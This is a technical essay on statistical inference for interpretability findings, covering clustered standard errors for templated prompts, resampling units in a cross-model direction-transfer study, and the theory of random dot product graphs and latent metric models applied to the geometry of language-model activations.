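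A correlation of 0.3 is plausible, although the right value depends on the data. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses per prompt, its 2,400 responses provided only as much information as 407 independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for clustering made a negligible difference for human votes on chatbot answers, where hardly anyone reused a prompt.

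Researchers can also avoid estimating ρ by using clustered standard errors, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. To get the squared clustered standard error, they multiply the two deviations from the mean for every ordered pair of different questions in the same group, sum these products, divide by n², and add the result to the usual squared standard error. The products tend to cancel if scores within a group are unrelated, while each group counts as a single observation if its scores are identical.

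With few groups, the interval also needs a larger multiplier on the standard error. The multiplier rises from the usual 1.96 to about 2.09 with 20 equally sized templates and 2.78 with five. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated texts grouped by author and found that formula-based intervals were accurate only when corrected for both the effective sample size and the number of groups.

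The figure of 65 applies to claims about new templates. If the claim covers only the 20 templates used, differences between them are not sampling error, and the standard error is about 6.6 times smaller. Clustering can also make comparisons more precise. If each true statement has a false partner from the same template, subtracting one activation from the other removes whatever the template adds to both. The relevant ρ is then the correlation between these differences, which may be much lower. *Who Gets Named* makes a similar point about comparing models that all answered the same prompts, where applying the design effect would correct the standard error in the wrong direction.

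The formula applies to averages, and most geometric quantities are not averages. An angle depends on thousands of coordinates, each with its own within-template correlation, so it has no single effective sample size. Resampling whole templates and recomputing the angle each time is safer.

### Closed sets of concepts

There are only seven days of the week, so average activations for all seven are not a sample from a larger population of days. This rules out a bootstrap over days, which would estimate sampling variation by redrawing the seven days with replacement and repeating the analysis. Each redraw would include only 4.6 different days on average, and fewer than 1% of redraws would include all seven. The textbook interval for a correlation also assumes that the data points are random draws, so it is wrong to use it when they are days.

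The contexts in which the days of the week appear can vary, as can the prompts and the model. A better design is to collect many contexts, put all seven days into each, and resample whole contexts, recomputing all seven average activations together each time. If a context shifts all seven activations by the same amount, the circle formed by the averages moves but keeps its shape, so that variation doesn't add uncertainty about the shape.

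Whether a set is closed also depends on the claim. The weekdays are a complete set for a claim about weekdays. But someone who concludes from days and months that language models represent cyclic concepts as circles is treating them as a sample of two from all cyclic concepts. Modell's 29,503 songs, films and books are a sample for almost any claim, since many other works have release dates. The 100 hues that Savietto and colleagues used are an intermediate case because they form a grid on a continuous range. Using only 100 could hide fine detail, but that would be a resolution error rather than a sampling error.

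### Eleven models and ninety pairs

The choice of sampling unit can change a conclusion, as an experiment on carrying directions between models shows. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 11 models from five families. They found a correctness direction in one model, the source, by averaging the difference between right and wrong answers over 50 labelled questions. They then carried it into another model, the target, through a linear map that predicts the target's activations from the source's. They used the carried direction to choose the target's answers to 500 multiple-choice questions from ARC, a science benchmark.

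They measure recovery, which is how much the carried direction improves on the target's usual accuracy, divided by how much the target's own direction improves on it. For example, Gemma-2-9B gets 64% of the questions right with the usual scoring and 85% with its own direction. A carried direction that reached 79% would gain 15 of those 21 points, a recovery of about 71%.

In one condition, Armstrong and colleagues trained the map on ordinary questions plus unlabelled answer candidates from other datasets. Nine models qualified as targets, each with ten possible sources, giving 90 pairs. Average recovery was 73%. Resampling the pairs gave a 95% interval of [64, 81]. Resampling the models, and weighting each pair by how often its source and target were drawn, gave [41, 93].

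The model-level interval is about three times as wide because the pairs share models. Most of the models appear in 18 of the 90 pairs, so a model that makes a poor source lowers many results at once. The two smallest models were poor sources in a closely related condition, where the map's training data included ARC answer candidates. Recovery from them ranged from −25% to 89% across targets, while every larger source recovered at least 86%. Resampling pairs treats those low results as independent. By a rough calculation from the interval widths, the 90 pairs provide about as much information as ten independent pairs.

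The choice of resampling unit matters most for the map trained on ordinary questions alone. Its average recovery on ARC was 16%, with an interval of [2, 30] from resampling pairs and [−23, 46] from resampling models. The first interval would support concluding that this map transfers some of the improvement, but the second includes zero, so the map may transfer none.

Armstrong and colleagues use the model-level intervals throughout, which are better for a claim about other models. The pair-level interval would suit a study in which no model appeared in more than one pair. Neither is right for a claim about these 90 pairs only, because all the pairs are already in the data. The relevant variation is then in the prompts, and average recovery ranged from 66% to 79% across five random draws of the prompts used to obtain the direction and the map.

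Even the interval [41, 93] may be too narrow. Nine of the 11 models come from three families, and models in a family probably resemble each other, but the bootstrap resamples them as if they were independent. It also leaves out variation from the choice of the 500 test questions, which stayed the same throughout.

### Does sampling error matter for a fixed model?

A sceptic could object that most of this is unnecessary. A released model's weights don't change, and researchers can generate another thousand prompts in minutes, so any sampling error should soon be too small to matter.

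Some claims about one model don't need to generalise to others. Armstrong and colleagues studied refusal directions, which make a model decline requests. Within a model, a direction built from only 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts had on average 97% of the effect of one built from 128 of each, with an interval of 91% to 101%. Because so few prompts are needed, researchers could rerun the analysis on each new model instead of generalising from earlier ones. Trott accepts that generalisability is not a concern if the goal is to describe individual models, but he replies that the field mostly seems to be looking for mechanisms that recur across models.

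The objection is weaker for claims about new kinds of prompt, because the prompts that are easy to produce are usually similar to those already tested. Poulis and colleagues could have added thousands of cities to their list without learning that a short question changes the direction. New templates and tasks take more work, though most studies could feasibly include a few hundred templates.

Adding prompts hardly reduces the uncertainty in claims about models in general. The interval of [41, 93] is wide because there are only 11 models, and Trott notes that most models have no alternative training runs for researchers to study. Developers also keep retraining and replacing their models, which can change a result. Ying and colleagues tested how well probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth detect sycophantic lying, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored 0.74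 in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, before the training that turns it into a chatbot, and 0.62 in the chat version.

When data is easy to generate, a wrong interval can also look more convincing. With 200,000 prompts from 20 templates and a within-template correlation of 0.3, an interval for new templates would be about 55 times too narrow if it treated the prompts as independent.

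## What latent-position statistics guarantees

Whether points form a loop or fall into clusters depends on the positions of many points, each with its own error, so an interval for a single average or angle isn't enough to support a claim about shape. Latent-position statistics deals with this problem, mostly for networks, where the data are links between items. *Statistical inference on random dot product graphs* (Athreya, Fishkind and colleagues, 2017) surveys the main results for one model simple enough to analyse in detail.

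### The random dot product graph

Suppose a researcher can see who is friends with whom in a social network but not the interests that bring people together. A latent position model assigns each person, or node, an unobserved position, and the probability that two people are linked is a function of their positions.

In a random dot product graph, each position is a vector of d coordinates, and the link probability is the dot product of the two vectors. Two nodes are likely to link if their vectors are long and point in similar directions. If we stack the positions of all n nodes as the rows of a matrix X, the link probabilities form the matrix

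P = XXᵀ.

Each pair of nodes links with the probability given in P, independently of every other pair. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 for each link and a 0 elsewhere. The researcher observes A and wants to recover X.

Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the shapes the positions can form. No position vector can be longer than 1, and the angle between any two can't exceed 90°. The positions can still form a loop, but the origin can't be at its centre.

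The model covers several kinds of structure that interpretability researchers look for. If there are only a few distinct positions, the nodes fall into groups, and the probability of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. This is called a stochastic block model. If the positions in a group share a direction but differ in length, the nodes with longer position vectors have more links. With enough dimensions, a random dot product graph can also approximate other latent position models if their probability matrices have no negative eigenvalues.

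### Spectral embedding

If the researcher knew P, she could recover the positions with matrix algebra. Since she only has A, she applies the same algebra to A and hopes that the noise does little damage. The method uses eigenvectors, which are the directions that a matrix stretches without turning, and eigenvalues, which are the amounts of stretch. It has four steps:

1. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of A, scaling each eigenvector to length 1.
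2. Keep the d eigenvalues that are largest in absolute value, with their eigenvectors.
3. Multiply each of these eigenvectors by the square root of the absolute value of its eigenvalue.
4. Put the results side by side as columns. Row i is the estimated position of node i.

For example, if 1,000 nodes all have the one-dimensional position 0.5, every pair links with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the diagonal entries of the link-probability matrix P are also set to 0.25, P has a single non-zero eigenvalue, 1,000 × 0.25 = 250. Its eigenvector has 1,000 equal entries of 1/√1,000, or about 0.0316. Multiplying each entry by √250, or about 15.8, gives 0.50, the true position of every node.

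The method works on A even though the noise is larger than the signal. The squared entries of P add up to 62,500, while the squared differences between A and P add up to about 187,500. The signal lies entirely along one direction, with eigenvalue 250. Because the noise spreads over all 1,000 directions, its largest eigenvalue is about 27. The leading eigenvector of A is therefore close to that of P.

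### Positions are recoverable only up to rotation

Rotating all the positions together leaves their dot products unchanged, and therefore the link probabilities too. In matrix terms, a rotation multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix W, and

(XW)(XW)ᵀ = XWWᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ,

because WWᵀ is the identity matrix. The same goes for mirror images, since W can be a reflection.

A statement about latent positions is testable only if it stays true when the whole configuration is rotated or reflected. Claims about distances, angles and lengths meet this condition, as does the claim that seven groups lie in calendar order around a loop. Claims that the groups run clockwise or that the second coordinate represents the season do not.

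The number of coordinates is also ambiguous. Xie and Xu (2019), in *Efficient Estimation for Random Dot Product Graphs via a One-step Procedure*, note that any set of positions has an equivalent in a higher dimension, most simply the same positions with an extra coordinate of zero. They rule this out by requiring the positions to vary enough to use all d dimensions.

### Uniform consistency

An estimator of positions is uniformly consistent if its largest error over all the nodes shrinks to zero as the network grows. Athreya and colleagues give such a result for spectral embedding. With a probability that tends to 1, some rotation W brings every estimated position within

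C √d (log n)² / √δ

of the true one. Here C is a constant that doesn't depend on n, and δ is the largest expected number of links for any node.

The result requires the positions to span exactly d dimensions and δ to grow slightly faster than (log n)⁴. It also requires the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of P to stay above a fixed fraction of δ, so that no dimension becomes too weak to detect.

Claims about shape need a bound on the largest error because a bound on the total allows serious outliers. As n grows, the sum of the squared errors over all nodes approaches a constant, which is 0.75 in the example with positions of 0.5. With 1,000 nodes, that total could mean that every node is off by about 0.03, or that 999 are exactly right and one is off by 0.87, which is further than the true position is from zero. On a loop, one such node could look like a bridge across the middle. The uniform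 bound rules this out once the network is large enough.

The uniform bound also strengthens the guarantee for clustering. Earlier results limited the total error, which let statisticians show only that the number of misclassified nodes grows no faster than log n. Athreya and colleagues report that, with the uniform bound, the standard k-means clustering method puts every node in the right group with high probability in a large enough network, under suitable conditions on density and signal.

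None of these results gives the number of nodes needed. For 1,000 nodes that link with probability 0.25, the expression (log n)²/√δ is about 3, while no position is longer than 1. Even if C were 1, it would take nearly 40 million nodes to guarantee errors below 0.1. Athreya and colleagues found that an earlier bound on the misclassification rate was around a million in one simulated example, though a rate can't exceed 1. Wu and Xie (2025), in *SANVI*, cite a sharper rate of √(log n / n), which is 0.08 for 1,000 nodes, but it also has an unspecified constant. To get an interval, we need the distribution of the error.

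### An interval for one node

The central limit theorem for spectral embedding supplies that distribution. For a node at position x, the error after the right rotation is approximately normal in a large network. It has mean zero and covariance Σ(x)/n, where

Σ(x) = Δ⁻¹ E[X₁X₁ᵀ (xᵀX₁ − (xᵀX₁)²)] Δ⁻¹ and Δ = E[X₁X₁ᵀ].

X₁ stands for the position of a randomly chosen node, and E for the average over such choices. The term xᵀX₁ − (xᵀX₁)² is the variance of a single link, since a link that appears with probability q has variance q − q². Δ measures how large the positions' components are along each direction. Because the formula contains the inverse of Δ, errors are largest along the directions where those components are smallest.

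Athreya and colleagues state the theorem for positions drawn at random from a distribution. Xie and Xu prove a version in which the positions are fixed but unknown. They also let the link probabilities shrink as the network grows, as long as the typical number of links per node grows faster than (log n)⁴.

In one dimension the formula is easy to work out. Suppose every node has position √p, so every pair links with probability p. Then Δ = p, and the average in the middle is p(p − p²). The variance of √n times the error is therefore

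p(p − p²)/p² = 1 − p.

For p = 0.25 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.75/1,000), or 0.027, and the 95% interval for one node is about 0.50 ± 0.054.

We can check this by counting links. A node's estimated position is roughly its number of links divided by n√p, which is 500 here. A node has 250 links on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 13.7. Dividing that standard deviation by 500 gives 0.027 again. The relevant sample size is therefore the number of other nodes that each node could link to.

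The interval applies to a single node chosen in advance. Among 1,000 nodes, about 50 will fall outside their own intervals, so a claim about all the nodes needs wider intervals. The last column of the table uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of nodes.

| Nodes | 95% interval for one chosen node | Interval that covers all nodes at once |
|---|---|---|
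| 100 | ± 0.17 | ± 0.30 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.054 | ± 0.11 |
| 10,000 | ± 0.017 | ± 0.040 |

The true positions in this example are identical, but the estimates scatter around 0.5, so a researcher who plotted them might conclude that the nodes differ. The scatter in any such plot combines real differences with estimation error, and the theorem predicts how much comes from error.

In two dimensions, the error can be much larger in one direction than in the other. Athreya and colleagues simulated a network split into two groups, with 60% and 40% of the nodes. Pairs link with probability 0.5 if both nodes are in the smaller group and 0.42 otherwise. The groups' true positions are 0.28 apart, mostly along the weaker of the two dimensions. For a node in the larger group in a network of 16,000, the formula gives a standard error of 0.006 along the stronger dimension and 0.029 along the weaker one. The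 estimates form long ellipses stretched in roughly the direction that separates the groups. As the simulated networks grew from 2,000 to 16,000 nodes, the observed covariances approached the predicted ones. A clustering method that allowed for elliptical clusters made fewer mistakes than k-means, which works best with round ones.

Spectral embedding's estimates can be made more precise. Xie and Xu show that the method ignores some information because it treats all links as equally noisy, although a link with probability 0.5 varies more than one with probability 0.95. They correct the spectral estimate once, using the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed links given the positions. In large networks, the corrected estimate is never less precise than the original.

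The gain from the correction can be modest. If half the nodes in a one-dimensional model have position 0.95 and half have position 0.5, Xie and Xu's formulas imply that the correction would shorten the interval for a node at 0.95 by about 9%. Wu and Xie warn that the correction can be numerically unstable in small networks. They propose a Bayesian method that gives each position an approximate probability distribution, and prove that in large networks this distribution is close to normal, with the efficient variance. Researchers could use this method to compute intervals without the covariance formula.

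### Testing whether two networks share a geometry

Athreya and colleagues describe two tests for comparing networks. One is for two networks on the same nodes, when the researcher knows how the nodes match. Its null hypothesis is that the two sets of latent positions are identical up to a rotation.

The researcher embeds both networks and rotates one set of estimates to fit the other as closely as possible. The Procrustes distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences that remain. This distance is never zero in practice, because both sets contain errors, so she needs to know how large it would be if the null hypothesis were true. She can find out with a bootstrap:

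1. Treat the estimated positions from the first network as the truth, and simulate two new networks from them.
2. Embed both and compute their Procrustes distance.
3. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of simulated distances at least as large as the observed one, with a small correction.
4. Do the same with the positions from the second network, and report the larger p-value.

Athreya and colleagues applied the test to 42 brain scans, two from each of 21 people. They turned each scan into a network of 70 brain regions and embedded it in four dimensions. The test generally didn't reject the null hypothesis for two scans of the same person and often rejected it for scans of different people. A useful test should do this, although failing to reject doesn't show that two networks are the same. Athreya and colleagues compared all 861 pairs of scans without correcting for the number of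 tests, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

The test is weak against changes to a few nodes because the estimation errors of all the nodes add up. In the example where every position is 0.5, each network contributes an error of about √0.75, or 0.87, to the distance. The theory guarantees detection in large networks only if the true distance stays above the sum of these two errors, 1.73. Moving all 1,000 nodes by 0.055 would just exceed that threshold, but no change to a single node could. In simulations with three-dimensional positions, the chance of detecting one changed node never rose much above 25%.

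The simulated test did better when five or ten nodes changed. An alternative that embeds both networks jointly, and so needs no rotation afterwards, did better still, especially in networks of 30 to 250 nodes. But both tests used the true link probabilities to calculate the null distribution. Athreya and colleagues say that without this knowledge they would have needed tens of thousands of nodes to detect so few changes.

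The other test doesn't require matching nodes, or even networks of the same size. Its null hypothesis is that the two sets of positions come from the same distribution, up to a rotation. The test uses a kernel, a function that scores how close two points are. The test statistic is the average kernel value over pairs within the first network, plus the average over pairs within the second, minus twice the average over pairs with one node from each. With a suitable kernel, the statistic tends to zero if the distributions are the same and to a positive number if they differ. A p-value can be computed by permutation or a bootstrap.

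The two tests can disagree. Suppose one network has seven groups of nodes, named after the days of the week, arranged around a circle in calendar order, and a second network has the same circle with the names shuffled. The distribution of positions is the same in both networks, so the kernel test shouldn't reject its null hypothesis. The Procrustes test should reject its own, because Tuesday is in a different place relative to Monday.

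That example also shows a limitation of the kernel test, which requires the d eigenvalues of Δ to be distinct. If two are equal, the embedding's orientation within some plane is not determined, and two networks with the same distribution can produce embeddings rotated by different angles. Seven equally large groups evenly spaced around a circle violate the condition because they vary equally in both directions of the circle's plane, which makes two eigenvalues equal. This is especially inconvenient for researchers who study regular shapes. Athreya and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is restrictive and excludes some simple block models with three or more equal groups.

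### Weighted links and curved surfaces

Links in real data often have measured strengths rather than values of zero or one. *Weighted Random Dot Product Graphs* (Marenco, Bermolen and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to these weighted links. Each node has a sequence of latent positions, and the dot product of two nodes' k-th positions is the average k-th power of the weight between them. The first positions therefore give the average weight, and the second give the average squared weight. To estimate the k-th positions, a researcher raises every entry of the weight matrix to the power k and applies spectral embedding to the result.

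Marenco and colleagues extend the guarantees to weighted graphs. For each k, they prove that the largest error over all nodes shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and that the errors are approximately normal. The weights can be unbounded as long as very large ones are rare. The logarithmic factor grows with k and with how often extreme weights occur.

The extra positions can reveal structure that averages miss. Marenco and colleagues simulated 2,000 nodes in two equal groups, with links between half of all pairs. Most weights had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Weights within the second group followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5.1, which varies much more. The groups were nearly indistinguishable in the embedding of the weights but separated clearly in the embedding of the cubed weights. Higher powers need more data because a few extreme values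 dominate them. In another simulation, with 200 nodes, the positions for the weights were fairly accurate, but those for their fourth powers were noticeably worse.

The model still describes weights between pairs of items. For a table with one row per item and one column per measurement, such as a set of activations, statisticians use a related latent metric model.

Latent positions can also lie on a curve or a curved surface. *Learning Submanifolds for Subsequent Inference on Random Dot Product Graphs, Part 1* (Trosset and Priebe, 2026) describes why this should be common. Suppose the nodes are dates, and the chance of a link depends smoothly on how far apart two dates are in the year. The hidden variable has one dimension, but the positions usually need many coordinates for their dot products to reproduce these probabilities. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the positions then form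 a loop in that higher-dimensional space.

On a curved surface, the straight-line distance between two points can be much shorter than the distance along the surface. Trosset and Priebe estimate the distance along the surface by finding the shortest path through links between neighbouring points, much as Modell and colleagues did for years and dates. They prove that, with enough extra nodes from the same surface and a suitable neighbourhood size, these path lengths converge to the true distances for all pairs of points. The proof depends on uniform consistency, which keeps every estimate inside a thin tube around the surface, so no stray point can create a shortcut. They say they chose spectral embedding for this property, though they don't believe it is the best possible estimator.

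They then use the distances for inference about a fixed set of nodes, such as testing whether two groups differ. As the number of extra nodes grows, the procedure's performance approaches that of one that uses the exact surface. They stress that this isn't a consistency result, because with only ten nodes of interest, the test may have little power even on a perfectly known surface.

So far this is theory, since Trosset and Priebe leave simulations to a sequel. Their sufficient conditions are also very strict. Guaranteeing every distance on a circle to within 10% would require the gaps between sampled positions and the errors in estimating them to total less than 0.03% of the radius, which would take many millions of nodes. The method may well work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

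### What happens when the assumptions fail

The guarantees assume that links are independent once the positions are given. If they aren't, as when prompts share a template, the intervals will usually be too narrow. Suppose a node's 1,000 possible links come in ten batches of 100, with a correlation of 0.3 within each batch. The design effect is then 30.7, so an interval of ± 0.054 should be about ± 0.30. Shared noise can also add a large eigenvalue, which spectral embedding would turn into a dimension unrelated to the latent positions.

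The model also assumes that dot products of d coordinates can reproduce the link probabilities. If the true structure needs more dimensions, an embedding in d dimensions leaves part of it out, and more data doesn't help. Some structures don't fit an ordinary dot product in any number of dimensions. For example, suppose nodes link with probability 0.1 within each of two groups and 0.5 between them. Each group's position would need a squared length of 0.1, but the dot product of two such vectors can't exceed 0.1, so it can't reach the required 0.5.

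The generalised random dot product graph computes link probabilities by adding the products of some coordinates and subtracting the products of others. But some transformations of the positions change the distances between them without changing the link probabilities. Wu and Xie restrict the positions so that only rotations and reflections, which preserve distances, still leave the link probabilities unchanged. Distances are then well defined, although they depend partly on this choice of restriction.

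Researchers also have to choose the number of dimensions, d, which the theorems take as known. They usually plot the eigenvalues in order of size and look for a sharp drop. Choosing too few dimensions can merge distinct positions, as when a circle viewed from the side looks like a line, while choosing too many adds coordinates that are mostly noise. In 2017, Athreya and colleagues cited evidence that clustering can survive a wrong choice, but they described the wider question of robustness as open. An interval that takes d as given leaves out the uncertainty from choosing it with the same data.

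Lastly, the network must contain enough signal. If each node still has only a handful of links as the network grows, the errors don't shrink. Even in a dense network, noise can hide a weak dimension. In the simulated network with groups of 60% and 40%, the dimension that separates the groups has an eigenvalue of about 19 at 1,000 nodes, while noise alone produces eigenvalues of up to about 31. A plot of the eigenvalues would show one clear dimension, and a researcher could easily conclude that there is only one group. At 16,000 nodes, the eigenvalue is about 298 and the noise reaches only 125, so the second dimension is clearly visible.

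## How far the guarantees carry over to neural network activations

Statisticians have proved consistency results for both networks and tables of measurements, and some of them have applied their ideas to language models. Their work helps explain why curves and loops might appear in activations, and suggests how to look for them. But activations break several of the work's assumptions, and it doesn't yet provide confidence intervals for the shapes that researchers find.

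### The latent metric model

Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis*, discuss 72 photographs of a car from camera positions five degrees apart around a circle. Each photograph has 110,592 pixels, but only the camera angle changes, so the brightness of each pixel is a function of the angle. Their latent metric model generalises this:

Yᵢⱼ = Xⱼ(Zᵢ) + σEᵢⱼ.

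Here Yᵢⱼ is coordinate j of item i, and Zᵢ is the item's hidden value. Xⱼ is a random function that turns hidden values into values of coordinate j. Eᵢⱼ is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets its size. For a language model, an item would be an input, its hidden value might be a date, and Xⱼ would describe how coordinate j varies with the date. The Royal Statistical Society discussed the paper in October 2025 and published it in its journal in April 2026.

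The manifold's shape comes from comparing how the coordinates respond to two hidden values, z and z′. The kernel f(z, z′) is the expected product of Xⱼ(z) and Xⱼ(z′), averaged over the coordinates. If the kernel is continuous, each hidden value z has a position φ(z) such that the dot product of φ(z) and φ(z′) equals f(z, z′). As z varies, φ(z) traces out the manifold, which for the photographs is a loop. Whiteley and colleagues therefore derive from the correlations that the data lie near a manifold, rather than assuming it.

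The manifold has the same topology as the set of hidden values if no two hidden values produce identical responses in every coordinate. For example, a circle of angles then gives a loop, possibly bent, and a branching tree gives a branching tree. Distances along the manifold are also proportional to distances between hidden values under the stronger condition that, for nearby values, f depends only on how far apart they are.

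Daily temperatures in 265 European and nearby towns and cities violated the stronger condition. The shortest path along the manifold from Tallinn to Tripoli went through Scandinavia, Britain, Ireland, France and Spain before turning back towards Italy. If the condition had held, the path would have roughly followed the shortest route on the map. Whiteley and colleagues suggest that mountains and seas might disrupt the correlations along the direct route. In *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Whiteley et al*, Tengyao Wang (2025) expects such violations in realistic data and asks which weaker conditions would still give useful guarantees.

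### How closely principal component scores follow the manifold

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions that account for most of the spread in the data. An item's principal component scores are its coordinates along those directions. These scores recover the positions φ(Zᵢ) much as spectral embedding recovers latent positions in a network. The dot product of two items' data vectors, divided by the number of coordinates p, is an average of p products. When p is large enough, independent noise averages out and leaves roughly the dot product of the two positions. The n × n table of these averages takes the place of the adjacency matrix, and its leading eigenvectors and eigenvalues give the scores.

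Whiteley and colleagues prove a bound on the largest error over all n items. After a suitable rotation and division by √p, every item's scores are within a distance of order

1/√n + √(n/p)

of its true position, with high probability, as n and p/n both grow. The 1/√n term arises because the researcher has only a sample of hidden values. The √(n/p) term arises because each dot product averages over only p coordinates.

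The proof requires both the functions Xⱼ and the noise to be independent across coordinates. The positions must span a known, finite number of dimensions, r, and no dimension may become negligible as p grows. Very large values must also be rare.

The bound is useful only when there are many more coordinates than items. The next table shows the two terms, with the unknown constants set to 1, for the three datasets that Whiteley and colleagues analyse and for the activations on which Modell trained a probe for release dates.

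| Data | Items n | Coordinates p | 1/√n | √(n/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of a car | 72 | 110,592 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Daily temperatures | 265 | 1,450 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Gene activity in flatworm cells | 5,000 | 5,821 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Release dates in Llama 2-7b | 14,751 | 4,096 | 0.01 | 1.90 |

If the true positions have length 1, a bound of 1.9 is too loose to be useful. With 4,096 coordinates, the sum of the two terms is smallest at 64 inputs, where it is 0.25, and every further input loosens the bound.

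PCA can do better than this bound. Whiteley and colleagues simulated items from three groups with a fixed number of coordinates. As they added items, the error fell quickly and then seemed to rise slowly. With 200 coordinates, the three clusters stayed clearly visible but didn't get any tighter. This makes sense because more items can help locate a cluster's centre more precisely, but they don't reduce the noise in each item. Even if the researcher knew the three relevant directions exactly, noise with σ = 1 would displace each point by about √(3/200), or 0.12.

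The theorem gives only the order of the largest error, so it doesn't lead to an interval. The central limit theorem for random dot product graphs, by contrast, gives the error's approximate distribution. A more detailed version of the first theorem applies to finite samples. For an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it requires p/n to be at least a constant times r/(δε²), or somewhat less if extreme values are rarer. With r = 5, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1, that means at least 10,000 coordinates per item.

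That figure can't be taken literally because the constant is unknown. In an earlier version of the paper, *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data* (2022), Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy say they don't think their analysis is sharp enough to show how large n and p must be. They present their methods as exploratory and leave measuring uncertainty and formal testing to a later stage.

### Distance along a curve in a language model

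Modell and colleagues apply similar ideas to language models. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as dates with distance measured in days. Each value z has a representation φ(z), which they scale to length 1. They propose two hypotheses about φ.

The continuous correspondence hypothesis is that φ is continuous and maps different values to different representations. If so, the representations of a concept whose values form an interval lie on a curve that never crosses itself, and those of a cyclic concept lie on a closed loop. The near-perfect rank correlation for years in GPT-2 supports this hypothesis.

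The hypothesis puts almost no constraint on how weekdays are represented. Weekdays are seven separate values with nothing between Monday and Tuesday, so any seven distinct points satisfy the hypothesis, whether or not they form a ring. The hypothesis is more restrictive if the concept is a continuous weekly cycle, but Gupta and colleagues found very little represented between the days.

The other hypothesis is that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on distance. If d is the distance between z and z′, then

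φ(z) · φ(z′) = g(d²)

for some smooth function g that decreases at zero. It follows that path lengths in the concept and in representation space are proportional. Because both vectors have length 1,

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2φ(z) · φ(z′) = 2 − 2g(d²).

A vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, so g(0) = 1. For small d, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. Substituting this in gives

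‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) × d.

We can now cut a path η through the concept into many short steps. Each step has a matching step in representation space that is longer or shorter by the same factor. As the steps get finer, the total error of the approximation goes to zero. The matching path γ in representation space therefore has length

L(γ) = √(−2g′(0)) × L(η).

Suppose the cosine similarity between nearby dates is 1 − d²/1,800, with d in days. Then g′(0) = −1/1,800, and each day adds 1/30 to the path's length. The whole year makes a loop of length 365/30, or about 12.2. A flat circle of unit vectors can't be longer than 2π, or about 6.3, so this loop has to bend through more than two dimensions. A two-dimensional plot would hide the bending and could make evenly spaced dates look uneven.

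A match between a curve and a one-dimensional concept isn't evidence of anything if researchers can choose the distance after seeing the curve. For any smooth curve of years, they could define the distance between two years as the length of the curve between them, which makes the match perfect by construction. The switch to a logarithmic scale for years is a milder case of this problem.

The path-length theorem assumes exact representations, so it doesn't bound the error in a length estimated from a sample. In the example of dates, neighbouring representations are 0.033 apart. If each estimate has an independent error of length 0.05, the estimated distance between neighbours is about √(0.033² + 2 × 0.05²), or 0.078. Adding up the distances from each date to the next then gives a loop of length 28.5, when the true length is 12.2. Using one date per week gives about 12.7. The proof uses ever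 finer steps, but fine steps make the estimated length less accurate when the representations are noisy.

Equal noise everywhere would stretch all the short steps between dates by the same factor, so a correlation with the number of days wouldn't reveal the stretching. If winter dates were noisier than summer ones, winter would look longer, and a researcher could mistake this for a fact about the model.

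Modell and colleagues tested the hypotheses on colours and dates using an OpenAI model's text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages. The distances fitted well for dates and less well for colours, but only after they discarded all but the first few principal components. They doubt that the discarded components are mostly noise, since these often showed clear structure. Their explanation is that similarity in meaning is richer than a simple distance between dates or hues. The evidence therefore supports a claim about a chosen projection of the embeddings, not about distances in the full representation space.

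### The Manifold Probe

Modell's Manifold Probe is a method for estimating φ from labelled activations that also contain other information. Its model is

x = φ(z) + η(ξ),

where x is the activation, z is the value of the concept and ξ stands for everything else about the input. Modell assumes that z and ξ are independent. The average activation for a given z is then φ(z) plus a constant, so the curve is identified up to a shift.

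An ordinary linear probe tries to predict one chosen quantity, such as the year. The Manifold Probe also learns which functions of the year are easiest to predict. It looks for a function f₁ and a linear readout w · x + b that minimise the average of

(f₁(z) − w · x − b)².

The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise setting everything to zero would be a perfect solution. The probe then finds a function f₂ that is uncorrelated with f₁, and so on. A penalty on curvature keeps the functions smooth.

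The readout w is a filter rather than a pattern, so it doesn't show how activations move when the concept changes. A further regression therefore predicts the activation from each function, which gives a direction uₖ for each fₖ. The estimated curve is

φ̂(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … .

Modell fitted the probe to activations in Llama 2-7b for the 29,503 songs, films and books, and for 17,381 places in the United States, using half of each dataset for training and half for testing. At layer 16, the most predictable function of time was close to the release date, but the model also represented other functions of time. After a rotation that made the functions easier to interpret, the time functions roughly separated the decades, and many of the location functions picked out individual states.

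The only check on the estimated geometry is R² on the test half, which is the share of a function's variance that the readout predicts. It ranges from 0.34 to 0.44 for the five rotated time functions. Fitted noise would give an R² of about zero or below on new data, so the functions aren't just fitted noise. Modell gives no interval for the curve. The paper does report standard deviations for a steering experiment, but these describe how much the model's completions varied. In that experiment, adding points on the curve to the activations changed the years in the completions.

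With about 14,750 test works, an R² of 0.44 has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.01 if the works are independent. They may not be, because the inputs name the creator as well as the title. If songs by one artist appear in both the training and test halves, a probe can do well partly by using the artist's name. Putting all of an artist's works in the same half would prevent this.

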